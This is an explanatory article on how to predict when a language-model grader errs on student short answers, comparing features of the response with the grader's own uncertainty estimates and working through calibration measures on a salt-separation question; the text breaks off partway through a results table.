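# Response-based difficulty signals and model uncertainty estimates for language-model outputs

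## What are the two kinds of signal, and what are they for?

Large language models are now widely used to grade students' short answers, rate news summaries and pick the better of two replies written by other models. Some of their verdicts are wrong, and researchers can use two kinds of signal to guess which. A model-based uncertainty estimate comes from the model that gives the verdict (the grader). It can be based on the probability the grader assigned to the words of its verdict, how often it repeats the verdict when prompted again, or the confidence it reports. A response feature comes from the text being evaluated (the response). It can measure, for example, how closely the response matches a reference answer or how unusual it is.

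One question in a set of school science assessments asks students who had worked with mock rocks, "How did you separate the salt from the water?" The reference answer is "The water was evaporated, leaving the salt." One student wrote, "You put the water, a little bit, in a cup and leave it overnight." In the copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, this response has the label "partially correct". The label makes sense because leaving a little water out overnight is a decent way to evaporate it, but the student mentions neither evaporation nor the salt left behind.

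Suppose a grader calls this response correct. The model-based estimates might be a probability of 0.95 for the word "correct", the same verdict in four out of five repeats, and a stated confidence of 90%. All three numbers describe the verdict, so a teacher who reads them learns that the grader is fairly sure, but not what in the response might have caused it to make a mistake.

Response features are based on the student's words. The reference contains six distinct words, and the response shares two of them, "the" and "water", for an overlap of one third. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, computed this overlap along with several subtler features. They used a separate model to estimate whether each response follows from or contradicts the reference, and measured how far each response is from the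 five most similar responses in the dataset. Such features at least give a teacher something to check, but they can also mislead. "Letting the water evaporate" also has an overlap of one third and is labeled "correct", while "By pouring the water into the salt" has a higher overlap, one half, and is labeled "irrelevant".

Both kinds of signal can serve selective grading, in which a school accepts the automatic verdict on some responses and sends the rest to a person. Cong and colleagues argue that treating difficulty as a property of the response also gives a more interpretable account of why an answer is hard to grade, whereas work on confidence mostly draws on the model and so gives only indirect information about the student's answer. Their claim is about explanation, and a signal could explain errors well but predict them badly, or the reverse.

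These signals are most needed for half-right responses. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 mark 304 responses to two biology questions against ten yes-or-no criteria. On perfect and near-perfect responses, the GPT models differed from the expert on less than one criterion on average. On responses that met four to six criteria, GPT-4o with only two worked examples in its prompt differed on three or more. More examples narrowed the gap. A second human expert agreed closely with the first across the whole range, so human disagreement alone doesn't explain the larger differences on half-right responses.

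### Whose answer is the model unsure about?

Much of the research on uncertainty in language models concerns a different situation, in which the model writes the answer itself. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica. The model claims to be "100% confident" in its answer, but the answer fails a fact-check. Researchers hope that a good estimate of the uncertainty in the model's own statements will expose made-up facts.

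A grader's uncertainty is about its verdict on text that somebody else wrote. In the formal definition that *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gives, the grader *M* takes an input *x*, made up of a question, a response and a marking criterion, and returns a verdict *M(x)*. A confidence estimate should approximate the probability that *M(x)* equals the true verdict, *T(x)*. So a grader can be rightly confident that a response is terrible, and a model that could answer the salt question flawlessly may still be unable to tell what mark a teacher would give the student with the cup.

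Papers don't always distinguish confidence in the verdict from confidence that the student is right. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the difficulty study, converts every score into confidence that the student is right. A grader that is 90% sure a response is wrong therefore gets a score of 0.1. Someone who read that score as confidence in the verdict would think the grader was very unsure.

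The two situations overlap when the response is itself a model's output. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), one model answers questions and states its confidence, and for free-form answers a separate model decides whether the answer matches the right one. The writing model is uncertain about its answer and the grading model about its verdict, and either can be sure while the other is not. A study may record only the grader's uncertainty. For example, *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a model to choose the better of two chatbots' outputs and give its confidence in the choice from 0 to 100. Response features carry over to machine-written text fairly easily. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses features such as length, compression and digit count on 1,600 news summaries from 16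 summarization systems. Where the writing model's own uncertainty is available, a grader could use it as another response feature, one that student answers don't provide.

### Short answers and their five labels

Automatic short answer grading uses computers to assess brief free-text responses to factual questions. Much of the evidence on the two signals comes from two datasets, SciEntsBank and Beetle, which Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues prepared for a research competition (*SemEval-2013 Task 7*, 2013). SciEntsBank holds 10,804 responses to 197 assessment questions, including the salt question, in 15 areas of science. Beetle holds about 3,000 responses to 56 questions on basic electricity and electronics, typed by students using a computer tutor. Each response comes with a question, at least one reference answer and one of five labels.

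| Label | Meaning | Share of SciEntsBank | Share of Beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A complete and correct paraphrase of the reference | 41% | 42% |
| Partially correct or incomplete | Some of the reference's content, but not all | 24% | 23% |
| Contradictory | Explicitly contradicts the reference | 10% | 27% |
| Irrelevant | About the subject, but without the needed information | 25% | 3% |
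| Non-domain | No subject content, such as "I don't know" | under 1% | 5% |

The datasets are old, but researchers still use them. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen each scored 996 SciEntsBank responses three times. Many studies merge the labels, however, which changes what counts as an error. The three-way version combines "partially correct", "irrelevant" and "non-domain" into "incorrect", and the two-way version also includes "contradictory" in that label. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues use yes-or-no verdicts. Cong and colleagues do too in their confidence study, but they keep all five labels in their difficulty study. A grader that calls the cup response irrelevant makes a mistake under the five-way scheme but not under the two-way scheme, so accuracy figures from the two schemes aren't comparable.

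The labels have flaws of their own. Dzikovska and colleagues used automatic rules to convert SciEntsBank's labels from a finer scheme, then revised them by hand, and they acknowledge that the automatic conversion was not perfectly accurate. Four organizers agreed on about 100 examples and one of them then checked the whole test set, but they lacked the resources to check all the data. This can leave similar answers with different labels. On the salt question, the student who left the water in a cup overnight got "partially correct", while another who wrote, "By letting it sit in a dish for a day", got "irrelevant".

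### Doubt in the data and doubt in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data or the question, while epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge and shrinks as the model learns more. Shorinwa and colleagues give an example of each. Tomorrow's temperature is aleatoric because no amount of training data would let a model predict it with certainty. The seventh decimal of the square root of 2 is epistemic because GPT-4o mini got it wrong but could have learned it.

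For a model that judges other people's text, Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gives a sharper definition. Imagine the whole pool of experts whom the grader stands in for, and let *p* be the spread of labels they would give a response. If half would label the dish answer "irrelevant" and half "partially correct", that split is aleatoric uncertainty, and a grader that predicts the split exactly has made no error at all. Epistemic uncertainty is the grader's ignorance of *p*. Write *m* for the current best guess at *p*, and *H* for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Then

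*H(m)* = E[*H(p)*] + *I(y; p)*

The first term on the right is the expected disagreement among experts. The last term is the information that one more expert label, *y*, would give about *p*. Lail tested the split on 500 three-sided dice. The experimenter knew the true odds, but a language model had to judge them from descriptions. As Lail revealed actual rolls, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric estimate stayed at 0.85 to 0.87, close to the true 0.892.

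This matters for deciding what a person should look at. An expert's label on a response that the grader misunderstands teaches the system something. An expert's label on a response that splits the experts adds one more vote to a split. (A school might want a human decision there anyway, for reasons of fairness, but it shouldn't expect the doubt to go away.)

The model's numbers correspond only loosely to epistemic uncertainty, and the response's properties only loosely to aleatoric uncertainty. The confidence study by Cong and colleagues roughly adopts this pairing. It treats the grader's confidence as epistemic and estimates aleatoric uncertainty from how mixed the human labels are among similar responses. But a grader's probabilities may also spread over several labels because the response is vague. Lail's equation reflects this, since the total on the left contains both terms. An unusual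 response also isn't necessarily ambiguous. For example, a student can describe evaporation in words nobody else used and still leave a science teacher in no doubt.

### How to tell whether a confidence score is any good

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Among all verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, a calibrated grader gets about 80% right. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by sorting verdicts into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and averaging the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

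ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − mean confidence in bin *b*|

where *n_b* is the number of verdicts in the bin and *n* the number overall. Zero is perfect. The Brier score skips the bins. It takes each verdict's confidence, subtracts 1 if the verdict was right or 0 if it was wrong, squares the result and averages; lower is better.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The accuracy-rejection curve also depends on order, but is closer to how a school would use the scores. It plots the accuracy of the remaining verdicts as the least confident ones go to a person.

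The example below shows how much these measures can differ. The ten responses are real answers to the salt question with their human labels, but the verdicts and confidence scores are invented for an imaginary grader.

| Response | Human label | Grader's verdict | Confidence | Verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The water evaporated and left salt crystals. | correct | correct | 1.00 | yes |
| Let the water evaporate and the salt is left behind. | correct | correct | 0.99 | yes |
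| I do not know. | non-domain | non-domain | 0.98 | yes |
| The water dried up and left the salt. | correct | correct | 0.97 | yes |
| Because you can see salt in water. | irrelevant | irrelevant | 0.96 | yes |
| You put the water, a little bit, in a cup and leave it overnight. | partially correct | correct | 0.95 | no |
| The crystals were salt. | irrelevant | irrelevant | 0.94 | yes |
| By letting it sit in a dish for a day. | irrelevant | partially correct | 0.93 | no |
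| Evaporate. | partially correct | correct | 0.92 | no |
| I put it on the evaporating dish. | correct | partially correct | 0.91 | no |

Six verdicts are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of a right verdict with a wrong one. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 23 of them. The exception involves the cup response, which has slightly higher confidence than "The crystals were salt." The AUROC is therefore 23/24, or 0.96, which is excellent, but the calibration is very poor. All ten scores fall in the top bin, with a mean confidence of 0.955 and an accuracy of 0.6, so the expected calibration error is 0.355. The Brier score is 0.345.

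If every verdict had a confidence of 0.60 instead, expected calibration error would drop to zero and the Brier score would improve to 0.24. AUROC would fall to 0.5, because the score would be the same for correct and incorrect verdicts.

For a teacher with time to re-mark three responses, the badly calibrated score is better than the flat one. If the teacher re-marks the three lowest-scored responses, the grader's accuracy rises from 60% on all ten to 86% on the remaining seven. Re-marking a fourth lowers it to 83%, because the grader's verdict on that response was already right, and re-marking a fifth leaves five verdicts that are all right. With the flat score, the teacher might as well pick responses at random. A school that wants to accept only verdicts with a 95% chance of being right needs scores that are accurate as probabilities. Using the badly calibrated score, it would accept six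 verdicts, one of which is wrong.

Bad calibration is often the easier fault to fix. With some human-labeled responses, a developer can fit a curve that converts the raw scores into realistic ones. If the curve always rises, it doesn't change the order of the responses or the AUROC, so it can't fix the flat score, which doesn't rank the responses at all.

Real graders' confidence scores also cluster near the top of the scale, much as this one's do. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues pooled stated confidence and token-probability confidence across seven models, 86% of the scores were above 0.8. A low average calibration error can also hide a large error in one bin. In the confidence study by Cong and colleagues, agreement among repeated verdicts had the lowest expected calibration error of the five methods compared (0.029), but also the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any single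 bin (0.279).

Even a perfect calibration score depends on which questions the test contains, and confidence can look well calibrated while making no sense as a set of probabilities, as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. In their tests, models gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time.

### Another meaning of "response-based"

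Researchers use the phrase "response-based difficulty" for two different things. In the difficulty study, Cong and colleagues use it to mean how hard a particular student's response is to grade. They first estimate this from which of 17 graders graded the response correctly, using item response theory (a family of statistical models from educational testing). They then examine which features of the response are associated with that difficulty.

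In research on exams, "response" usually means the test-taker's answer, and "difficulty" means how hard the question is. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had 13 language models answer multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams to predict how hard human candidates would find the questions. Their "response-based signals" are whether the model answered correctly, the probability it gave to the right option, the entropy of its probabilities over the options, and the margin between its top two choices. Entropy and margin are model-based uncertainty estimates, so "response-based" here includes the kind of measure that Cong and colleagues contrast with response-based difficulty.

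## How is uncertainty computed from a model's probabilities, samples and statements?

A survey by Shorinwa and colleagues divides the methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty into four families. Token-level methods use the probabilities of the tokens in the output. Self-verbalized methods have the model output a confidence estimate. Semantic-similarity methods draw several answers to the same prompt and compare their meanings. Methods from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, look for signs of uncertainty in the model's activations. Researchers have rarely used this last family so far, and the survey includes it mainly because it is promising.

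Other surveys group the methods differently. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides sampling methods into those that only compare the samples and those that also group them by meaning. It puts methods that use internal activations in the same category as those that use token probabilities, "latent information". *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by what the uncertainty is about (the input, the reasoning, the model's parameters or the prediction) and by how much computing they take. Most of the common methods fall under "prediction", so the four families distinguish them better.

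Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. White-box methods need the model's token probabilities or activations, while black-box methods need only the text it returns. A school that grades with a commercial model over the internet may only be able to use black-box methods.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the text so far, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole text *s* in reply to a prompt *x* is the product

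*p(s | x)* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p_L*

where *L* is the number of tokens and each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it.

Suppose a grader model writes a three-token comment on a student's response, and the tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36. This product shrinks as the text grows. A ten-token comment gets 0.35, slightly less than the short comment, even though every token in it has a probability of 0.9.

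Length normalization deals with this by taking the *L*-th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The short comment now scores about 0.71 and the long one 0.9. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability, is the reciprocal of this mean, so the short comment's perplexity is about 1.41. Ranking texts by perplexity therefore reverses the order given by the geometric mean.

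An average can hide a single low-probability token. If nine tokens are certain and one has a probability of 0.1, the geometric mean is still 0.79. That token could be the "not" in "does not mention evaporation". *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) therefore also uses the lowest token probability in the text, which would be 0.1 here.

All of these scores depend only on the tokens that the model actually wrote. Token entropy also takes in the alternatives:

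*H* = −Σ *p(w)* ln *p(w)*

The sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary, and the natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. For example, a model might write a token with a probability of 0.5 at two points in a text. The entropy is 0.69 nats if one other token had the remaining 0.5, and 1.50 nats if five other tokens had 0.1 each. The written token's probability is the same in both cases, but the entropy is higher in the second because the model had more alternatives. To score a whole text, researchers take the average or maximum entropy over its tokens.

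Token-level scores reflect uncertainty about wording as well as content. Shorinwa and colleagues give the example of a question about where Buckingham Palace is. A model can answer correctly in many different sentences, so each sentence has a low probability even if the model is certain of the location. Token-level scores can also understate uncertainty after an early mistake. If the first token of a name is wrong, the remaining tokens may be highly probable given that first token.

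### From tokens to a verdict

Verdicts are easier to handle than free text because a grader has to choose from a short list of labels. A developer can read off the probability of each permitted label and divide by their total. In their confidence study, Cong and colleagues define the confidence in a verdict *ŷ* as

confidence = *p(ŷ | u)* / Σ *p(y | u)*

where *u* is the prompt and the sum runs over all permitted labels *y*.

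For the student who left the salt water in a cup overnight, suppose the grader's probabilities at the point where it must give a label are 0.48 for "correct", 0.20 for "partially correct", 0.08 for "irrelevant", 0.03 for "contradictory" and 0.01 for "non-domain". These add up to 0.80, and the other 0.20 is on tokens that aren't labels, such as the first word of an explanation. Dividing each label's probability by 0.80 gives a confidence of 0.60 in "correct" and 0.25 in "partially correct".

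Dividing by the labels' total probability excludes outputs that aren't labels, but it can also hide how unlikely the model was to give a label at all. If "correct" had a probability of 0.006 and all the labels together had 0.01, the confidence would again be 0.60, although the model would almost certainly have written something other than a label. It's therefore worth checking the labels' total probability before relying on this confidence score.

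For yes-or-no verdicts, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues look at the 20 most probable tokens and add up the probabilities of the variants of "yes" and of "no" that differ only in capitalization. They use the total for the verdict the grader gave as its confidence, without dividing by the sum of the two totals. If the variants of "yes" total 0.72 and those of "no" total 0.18, the confidence in a "yes" is 0.72, whereas the normalized version would give 0.80. Two studies that both report "token probability" may therefore give different numbers for the same verdict.

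When the labels are scores, their probabilities also show how far apart the likely scores are. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) had models rate texts from 1 to 9 and compared the most probable score with the probability-weighted average of all scores. If a judge gives one summary a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and another a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, the most probable score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.2. The standard deviation can serve as an uncertainty estimate. It is about 0.5 for the first summary and 1.0 for the second, while normalized label confidence would be 0.6 for both.

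### Why a label's probability can be close to 1 after reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so the probability of the label depends on that reasoning as well as the prompt. If the reasoning concludes that the student is right, "correct" is almost the only sensible next word, and its probability will be close to 1 whether or not the reasoning is sound.

The law of total probability shows where the doubt has gone. Write *r* for one possible piece of reasoning. Then

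*p*(label | *x*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) × *p*(label | *x*, *r*)

where the sum runs over everything the model might have written before the label. Suppose 70% of the grader's possible lines of reasoning about the cup response conclude that it is correct and 30% that it is partially correct, and that the matching label then has a probability of 0.99. Any single run will show a confidence of 0.99. Over all runs, however, the probability of "correct" is only about 0.70. The uncertainty is about which line of reasoning the model will take, and a developer who looks at one label after one run can't see it.

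Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning. They tested it on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In 3,900 cases where the model's reasoning mentioned its final answer, they masked every mention and recalculated the answer's probability. They measured how well that probability separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 means random ordering and 1 means perfect ordering. The score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Masking the answer raised it to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

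That is good evidence that stating the answer early inflates its probability later, but it doesn't explain the whole effect. Token entropy recovered less than sequence probability did, rising from 0.071 to 0.329, compared with 0.481 without reasoning. Reasoning can also imply an answer without stating it. Length doesn't seem to be the cause, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

Text graders show the same narrowing. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate responses one at a time and measured how widely its probabilities were spread across the possible scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one set of test cases, the average standard deviation was 0.103 when the model gave a score immediately and 0.039 when it wrote an explanation first. The explanation narrowed the spread in all 12 of their comparisons across two models.

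A model may settle on its answer long before it states it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks models' confidence in their eventual answers as they reason, on a scale where 0 is the confidence without reasoning and 1 is the confidence after all of it. Most values lie near 0 or 1, and the change from one to the other usually happens within a single sentence. Gemma 4 26B often settled on its answer after 13–23% of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b, the model Cong and colleagues used as their grader, took 43–68%. The models' answers changed little during the rest of their reasoning.

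One way around the problem is to calculate the label's probability from the prompt alone, with no reasoning before it, as Cong and colleagues do. This avoids the inflation, but if the model reasoned to reach its verdict, the score is computed under different conditions from the verdict. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instead uses the whole reasoning trace. It measures how concentrated the probability is on the top few candidates at each token, and uses the resulting curve to predict whether the final answer is right.

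Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the effect into a test. They make the judge write one argument in favor of each permitted label, then show it each argument in turn and record the probability of every label. Suppose "correct" has a probability of 0.95 after an argument in its favor and 0.85 after an argument for "incorrect". The average is 0.90, and the verdict hardly depends on the argument. If the two probabilities are 0.97 and 0.04, the average is about 0.5 and the verdict simply follows whatever came before it. The method reports low uncertainty only if exactly one label has an average above a chosen threshold, and that label matches the judge's original verdict. (Despite the "black-box" in the title, it needs token probabilities.)

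### Confidence that the model states

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask for one in the prompt. Cong and colleagues tell the grader to give a probability between 0 and 1 along with its verdict. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues ask for a whole number *c* from 1 to 10 and convert it with the formula (*c* − 1)/9, which maps 1 to 0, 5 to 0.44, 8 to 0.78 and 10 to 1. The conversion is reasonable for a rating scale, but a model's "8 out of 10" may well correspond to a probability of 80%, so part of any measured calibration error could come from the formula.

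Xia and colleagues describe several variations. A developer can ask for several candidate answers with a confidence for each and keep the one with the highest. The developer can also ask for the confidence in a second prompt, after the model has answered. The model can use words such as "likely" instead of numbers, or rate each step of its reasoning before it rates the conclusion. Bouchard and Chauhan give a model a question and a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct. They score the reply as 1 for correct, 0 for incorrect and 0.5 for not sure. The model that checks the answer can be the one that wrote it or a different one.

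P(True) is intermediate between stated confidence and token probability. The developer asks the model whether its answer is right, then reads the probability of "yes" or "true" rather than the reply itself. Welch and colleagues divide the probability of "yes" by the sum for "yes" and "no". Names and definitions vary between papers. Welch and colleagues call the result "self-reported confidence", a term Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues use for a number the model writes. Liu and colleagues define P(True) as 1 minus the probability of "true", so their score measures uncertainty rather than confidence.

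A stated number can in principle reflect anything the model can describe, including a vague answer or a marking criterion that doesn't quite fit. But the number is generated text, like the verdict itself, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often the model is right. It is also coarse. Shorinwa and colleagues report that stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale and often comes in multiples of five. Some developers try to fix this through training. In LACIE, an approach the same paper describes, a model learns to express confidence by interacting with a second model that acts as a listener. The reward depends on how well the confidence the listener infers matches the answer's correctness.

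### Agreement among repeated answers

A grader model that gives the same verdict every time is presumably more certain than one whose verdict keeps changing. Setting the temperature above zero lets the model sometimes pick less probable tokens, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. The share of samples that agree is then a confidence score.

The result can depend on how the final verdict is chosen and the temperature at which the samples are drawn. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues draw five verdicts, take the majority as the final verdict and use its share as the confidence. Cong and colleagues first get a final verdict at a temperature of 0.1, then draw five more at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and use the share that match it as the confidence. Suppose the first verdict is "correct" and the five samples contain two "correct" and three "incorrect". The method of Cong and colleagues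 would return "correct" with a confidence of 0.4, while the majority method would return "incorrect" with a confidence of 0.6. With five votes between two labels, the majority score can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

Five votes are also a small sample. If a grader has a 90% chance of answering "correct" each time, all five votes will be "correct" 59% of the time, giving a perfect score of 1. In the experiments of Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, 89.5% of verdicts were unanimous and so received the same score.

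Free text needs a further step because differently worded samples can mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses semantic entropy, a measure of how spread out the samples are over different meanings, to find false statements.

1. The developer sends the same question ten times at a temperature above zero and collects ten comments.
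2. A language-inference model, which is usually much smaller, checks pairs of comments. If each comment implies the other, they go into the same group. Say that six comments point out that the student never mentions evaporation, three that the student doesn't say what happens to the salt, and one that nothing is missing.
3. The groups get probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
4. The entropy over the groups is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats.

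The entropy would be 0 if all ten comments had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if they all had different meanings. Bouchard and Chauhan divide the entropy by this maximum and subtract the result from 1 to get a confidence score, which is 0.61 here. This version counts the samples in each group, so it needs only their text. The original version adds up the probabilities of the sampled texts in each group, so it also needs token probabilities.

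Entropy and the agreement share measure slightly different things. If the ten comments had split 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the largest group would still have a share of 0.6, but the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.23 nats. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) makes a related distinction between uncertainty, which belongs to the question, and confidence, which belongs to a particular answer. In the original example, the question has an entropy of 0.90 whichever comment the teacher reads, while a comment about evaporation has a confidence of 0.6 and the claim that nothing is missing has a confidence of 0.1. A school deciding whether to trust a given verdict needs the confidence in that verdict.

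When the grader gives only labels, semantic entropy reduces to ordinary entropy over the labels, because each label is already its own group. Semantic entropy is more useful when the grader writes feedback, or when a model wrote the response being graded and a developer wants to estimate that model's uncertainty.

Grouping answers by meaning requires judgment. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question asking which city had Zeus as its patron god. "Olympia" and "Corinth" clearly differ, but "Olympia" and "Greece" neither match nor conflict. They therefore also propose a measure that treats the sampled answers as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar answers. It estimates the number of distinct meanings, which doesn't have to be a whole number.

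Developers can vary the prompt instead of the temperature, for example by rewording it or adding meaningless characters. For a grader, it makes sense to reword only the instructions, because rewording the student's answer could change the mark it deserves.

Sampling can reveal uncertainty that a single line of reasoning hides, because the model reasons afresh for each sample. This only works if the estimate compares the sampled answers. One older estimate averages the negative log-probability of the sampled texts without comparing them. If seven samples conclude "correct" and three "partially correct", each with a label probability of 0.99, this average is 0.01 for the labels, which suggests near certainty. The entropy over the labels is 0.61 because the samples disagree.

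Sampling can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues aim their method at answers that are both arbitrary and wrong, which are only a subset of false statements. If a grader always treats "leave it overnight" as a full description of evaporation, it will wrongly mark the cup response correct in all ten samples, so the agreement share will be 1 and the entropy will be 0.

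### Answers that never turn up in the sample

Ten samples can miss answers that a model would sometimes give. Suppose the missing-content example has a fourth comment with a true probability of 5%. That comment has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples. If the other three comments share the remaining 95% in the same proportions as before, the true entropy is 1.05 nats, not 0.90. Missing rare answers makes the model look more certain than it is, and this effect is larger with fewer samples.

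A developer with access to token probabilities can calculate the total probability of the answers that weren't sampled. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical model asked where St. Peter's Basilica and the Sistine Chapel are. The model starts its answer with "vatican" with probability 0.8, then stops with probability 0.6 or adds "city" with probability 0.4. The complete answer "vatican" therefore has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and "vatican city" has 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If those are the two sampled answers, all the other answers have a total probability of 1 − 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.20.

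The calculation only works if it includes the token that marks the end of a text. Without it, the probability of 0.8 for "vatican" includes the probability of "vatican city". Length normalization also causes problems. In this example, without the end token, it gives 0.8 for "vatican" and 0.57 for "vatican city", which add up to more than 1 and leave a negative probability for everything else.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tried using the missing probability itself as an uncertainty score and found it useful even with a single sample. However, if a model splits its probability evenly between two contradictory answers, the score falls to near zero once both have appeared. The missing 0.20 may also consist of other ways to say "Vatican City", in which case no meaning is missing. These problems don't arise when a grader picks from five labels and the developer can read all five probabilities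 directly.

### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, known as a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from those numbers. To build one for a grader, a developer would run it on responses that people have already marked, save the hidden state just before each verdict, and note whether the verdict was right. The probe then learns a weight for each number. For a new response with hidden state *h*, it estimates the chance that the verdict is right as

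*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

where *w* · *h* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and *b* is a constant. As a toy example with two numbers instead of thousands, let *h* be (2, −1), *w* be (0.8, 0.5) and *b* be −0.3. The sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and the estimated chance is 0.69.

Probes can be trained without human marks. Shorinwa and colleagues describe semantic entropy probes, which learn to recognize prompts that produced a high semantic entropy. Training requires repeated samples, but the trained probe gives an estimate from a single run. Like semantic entropy itself, the probe can miss errors that the model always repeats, because these have low entropy. Shorinwa and colleagues also cite work in which small classifiers predicted a large model's uncertainty from the activations of a smaller one. Some methods need no training, such as one described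 by Xia and colleagues that measures how far the hidden states of several sampled answers diverge.

A probe can pick up information that doesn't appear in the model's words or their probabilities, but Shorinwa and colleagues warn that probes reveal correlations, not causes. A hidden state encodes the text the model has just read, so a probe trained on a grader's mistakes could learn that short or oddly worded answers tend to be graded incorrectly. Its output would count as a model-based estimate because it is computed from hidden states, even though it would reflect features of the response.

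### Access and cost

The table shows what access to the grader each estimate needs and how many calls it needs per response, including the call that produces the verdict.

| Estimate | Access needed | Calls per response |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the verdict | Token probabilities | 1 |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 1, or 2 if the question comes afterwards |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 2 |
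| Agreement share | Text only | As many as there are samples, often 5 to 10 |
| Semantic entropy | Text only if it counts samples; otherwise token probabilities | As many as there are samples, plus a small model for grouping |
| Arguments for every label (Wagner and colleagues) | Token probabilities | 1 + *n* + *n*² for *n* labels |
| Probe | Hidden states and training data | 1, once trained |

For 1,000 student responses and five labels, stated confidence takes 1,000 calls, five repeats take 5,000, and the method of Wagner and colleagues takes 31,000. But calls differ in price. In Wagner and colleagues' method, 25 of the 31 calls per response only read label probabilities and generate hardly any text, whereas each repeat from a reasoning model generates a full line of reasoning. Welch and colleagues point out that repeats can run in parallel, so more repeats need not mean a longer wait,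 although they do cost more. Grouping ten comments by meaning requires checking at most 45 pairs, each in both directions, but the model used is small enough that the cost is minor.

Access to token probabilities depends on the provider and the model. Bouchard and Chauhan wrote in 2025 that many commercial interfaces don't offer it. In their experiments, they could read the probabilities of Gemini 1.0 Pro but not those of their version of GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues could use GPT-4o's. All three models are now old, and access may differ for their successors, so a developer has to check the current documentation for the exact model. Some interfaces give only partial access. If an interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens, a developer can't calculate the exact entropy, and a label outside the top 20 appears to have zero probability.

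An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gives access to everything, including the hidden states. Some are small enough to run on a desktop graphics card, as Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues did with their smaller graders, including gpt-oss-20b.

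## How well do these estimates find a model's errors?

On student answers, the three most common estimates find errors only a little better than chance. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared stated confidence, agreement among five votes and token probability across seven open-weight models as graders, three small (4 to 20 billion parameters) and four large (70 to 120 billion). The graders gave yes-or-no verdicts on responses from SciEntsBank, Beetle and RiceChem, which has 8,392 longer responses to four chemistry questions. About a quarter of the verdicts were wrong.

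| Estimate | Mean expected calibration error | AUROC, small graders | AUROC, large graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.166 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.61–0.64 |
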